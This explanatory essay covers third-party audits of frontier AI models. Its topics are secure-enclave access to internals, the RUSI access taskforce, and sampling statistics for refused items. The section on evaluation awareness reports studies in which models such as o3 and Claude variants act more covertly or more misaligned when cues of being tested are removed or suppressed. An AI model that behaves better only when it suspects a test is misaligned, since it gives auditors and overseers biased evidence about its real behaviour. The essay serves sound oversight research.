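The Gemini pilot tested only the model's answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, would extend the method to internals. It would add two layers to the enclave: a standard interface that gives the evaluator internal signals without the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave. It also describes three ways to deploy the system, which divide trust differently between the parties. The evidence so far is a threat model and an analysis of the remaining risks. The enclave hardware is ready for use, according to the proposal,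 but the interface still has to be built and tested.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests of a closely matching design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The tests ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips. The enclave slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use and by 33% when a tool was copying out activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform.

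Normally the CPU sends the GPU one recorded batch of instructions for each token. Most of the difference arises because the tool can't run inside such a recording, so the CPU has to send hundreds of separate instructions, and the enclave delays this traffic. Using the recording for every layer except those under study should recover some of the speed.

The 33% compares the tool inside an enclave with the same tool outside one. The post also gives timings for what appears to be another model. Ordinary generation took 0.445 seconds, the tool alone raised this to 1.567 seconds, and running the tool in an enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds, 4.9 times the original. An auditor with time for 299 ordinary answers could collect only 61, and the upper bound after a clean result would rise from 1% to 4.8%. The slowdown should be smaller when the model only has to process a fixed text, because it can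 process the whole text at once.

### What the RUSI taskforce recommends

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) focuses on protecting the developer. The report, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It gives what it calls indicative ratings of how much each kind of access could contribute to risks such as model theft.

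The taskforce makes three broad recommendations:

- Developers and evaluators should agree on common terms for access, possibly the AL1 to AL3 levels described earlier.
- They should develop shared standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access.
- They should update the risk ratings as they learn from real evaluations and security incidents.

Like the ICML proposal, the report recommends enclaves for access to weights, along with environments that block exports. It relies much more on ordinary security measures, such as contracts, vetting and expiring passwords. These are easier to adopt now, and developers may need them even with an enclave.

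Two of the report's ideas could cause problems for a statistical audit. It recommends logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries, which could show the developer what the auditor is testing. One solution is to keep the logs encrypted until the audit ends. The report also puts temporary changes to activations in the same high-risk category as permanent changes to weights. Activation patching lasts for only one forward pass, so auditors should ask developers to treat it separately.

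*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad agreement that secure infrastructure can allow deeper access, but developers have implemented much less of it than is technically feasible.

### Models that recognise a test

Secret prompts and honest records don't help if the model can tell tests from ordinary use and adjust its behaviour, an ability called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results are a biased sample of its behaviour in deployment.

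Suppose a model always behaves well on the tests it recognises. If it recognises half of 299 test inputs and fails on none, only about 150 of the results are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 2% instead of 1%. If it recognises 95% of them, about 15 are left and the bound is 18%. An auditor who has no idea how many it recognises can't calculate a bound.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that outside evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present. It cites an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the model o3's written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment is fairly direct evidence that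 awareness affects behaviour, and it required access to the model's reasoning but not its activations.

Apollo also cites findings from Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found unspoken signs of awareness in 6.5%. Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time with another tool that describes activations in words. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations of being tested in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

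The figures of 6.5% and 16% depend on how accurate the tools are. A tool with a 6.5% false-alarm rate would give the first figure even for a model that never suspected anything. However, IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites research in which frontier models very reliably distinguished tests from real use. A model could have this ability and seldom use it unprompted, so the two kinds of result don't necessarily conflict.

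Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning access and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to suppress evaluation awareness if the developer does so in its own tests. More generally, it wants them to get any kind of access that the developer's own evaluations relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the last rule seems sensible because without it the developer could correct for a bias that outside evaluators could not.

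An auditor can also reduce the bias by replaying real conversations from a committed log, which contain fewer signs of a test than invented prompts. Replaying is harder for agents, because the auditor has to simulate the websites and tools they used, and the model may detect the simulation.

### Counting what the auditor couldn't see

The auditor can start by counting redacted or refused items as failures, as accountants do with missing documents. Under AS 2315, if this doesn't change the conclusion, the auditor doesn't need to examine those items. If it does, the auditor should look for another way to get the evidence.

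Say a developer's billing records show a million conversations, but its committed log contains only 990,000. The auditor will accept a failure rate of up to 5%. It uses a public seed to draw 400 conversations from the log. The developer refuses to release 8 of them, and the auditor finds 4 failures among the other 392. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the failure rate, and the last column counts all 10,000 missing conversations as failures.

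| How the auditor treats the sample | Failures counted | Bound for the log | Bound for all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the refused items | 4 of 392 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Counts the refused items as failures | 12 of 400 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Tests the refused items in an enclave and finds 2 failures | 6 of 400 | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Also counts 3 other conversations that the model seemed to recognise as tests | 9 of 400 | 3.9% | 4.9% |

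The auditor has no reason to assume that the refused items resemble the rest, so it counts them as failures, and the model fails. The model would have passed if they had been left out. The developer then agrees to let the auditor's code test the refused items in an enclave that releases only the number of failures. With the true count, the model passes. This second look doesn't raise the risk of a wrong pass, because the auditor has only replaced worst-case assumptions with real results for the same sample.

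The model still passes when the auditor counts three suspected cases of evaluation awareness as failures, but a fourth would raise the bound to 5.2% and the model would fail. The tool that detects awareness may have missed some cases.

The auditor should also ask why the developer refused those eight items. A quarter of them were failures, compared with 1% of the others, which suggests the developer didn't choose them at random. Under AS 2315, accountants should consider whether missing evidence has implications for the risk of fraud or management's integrity. If the developer had instead refused access to something every test needs, such as a particular layer's activations, all 400 items would count as failures and the auditor could not pass the model on any claim about that layer.
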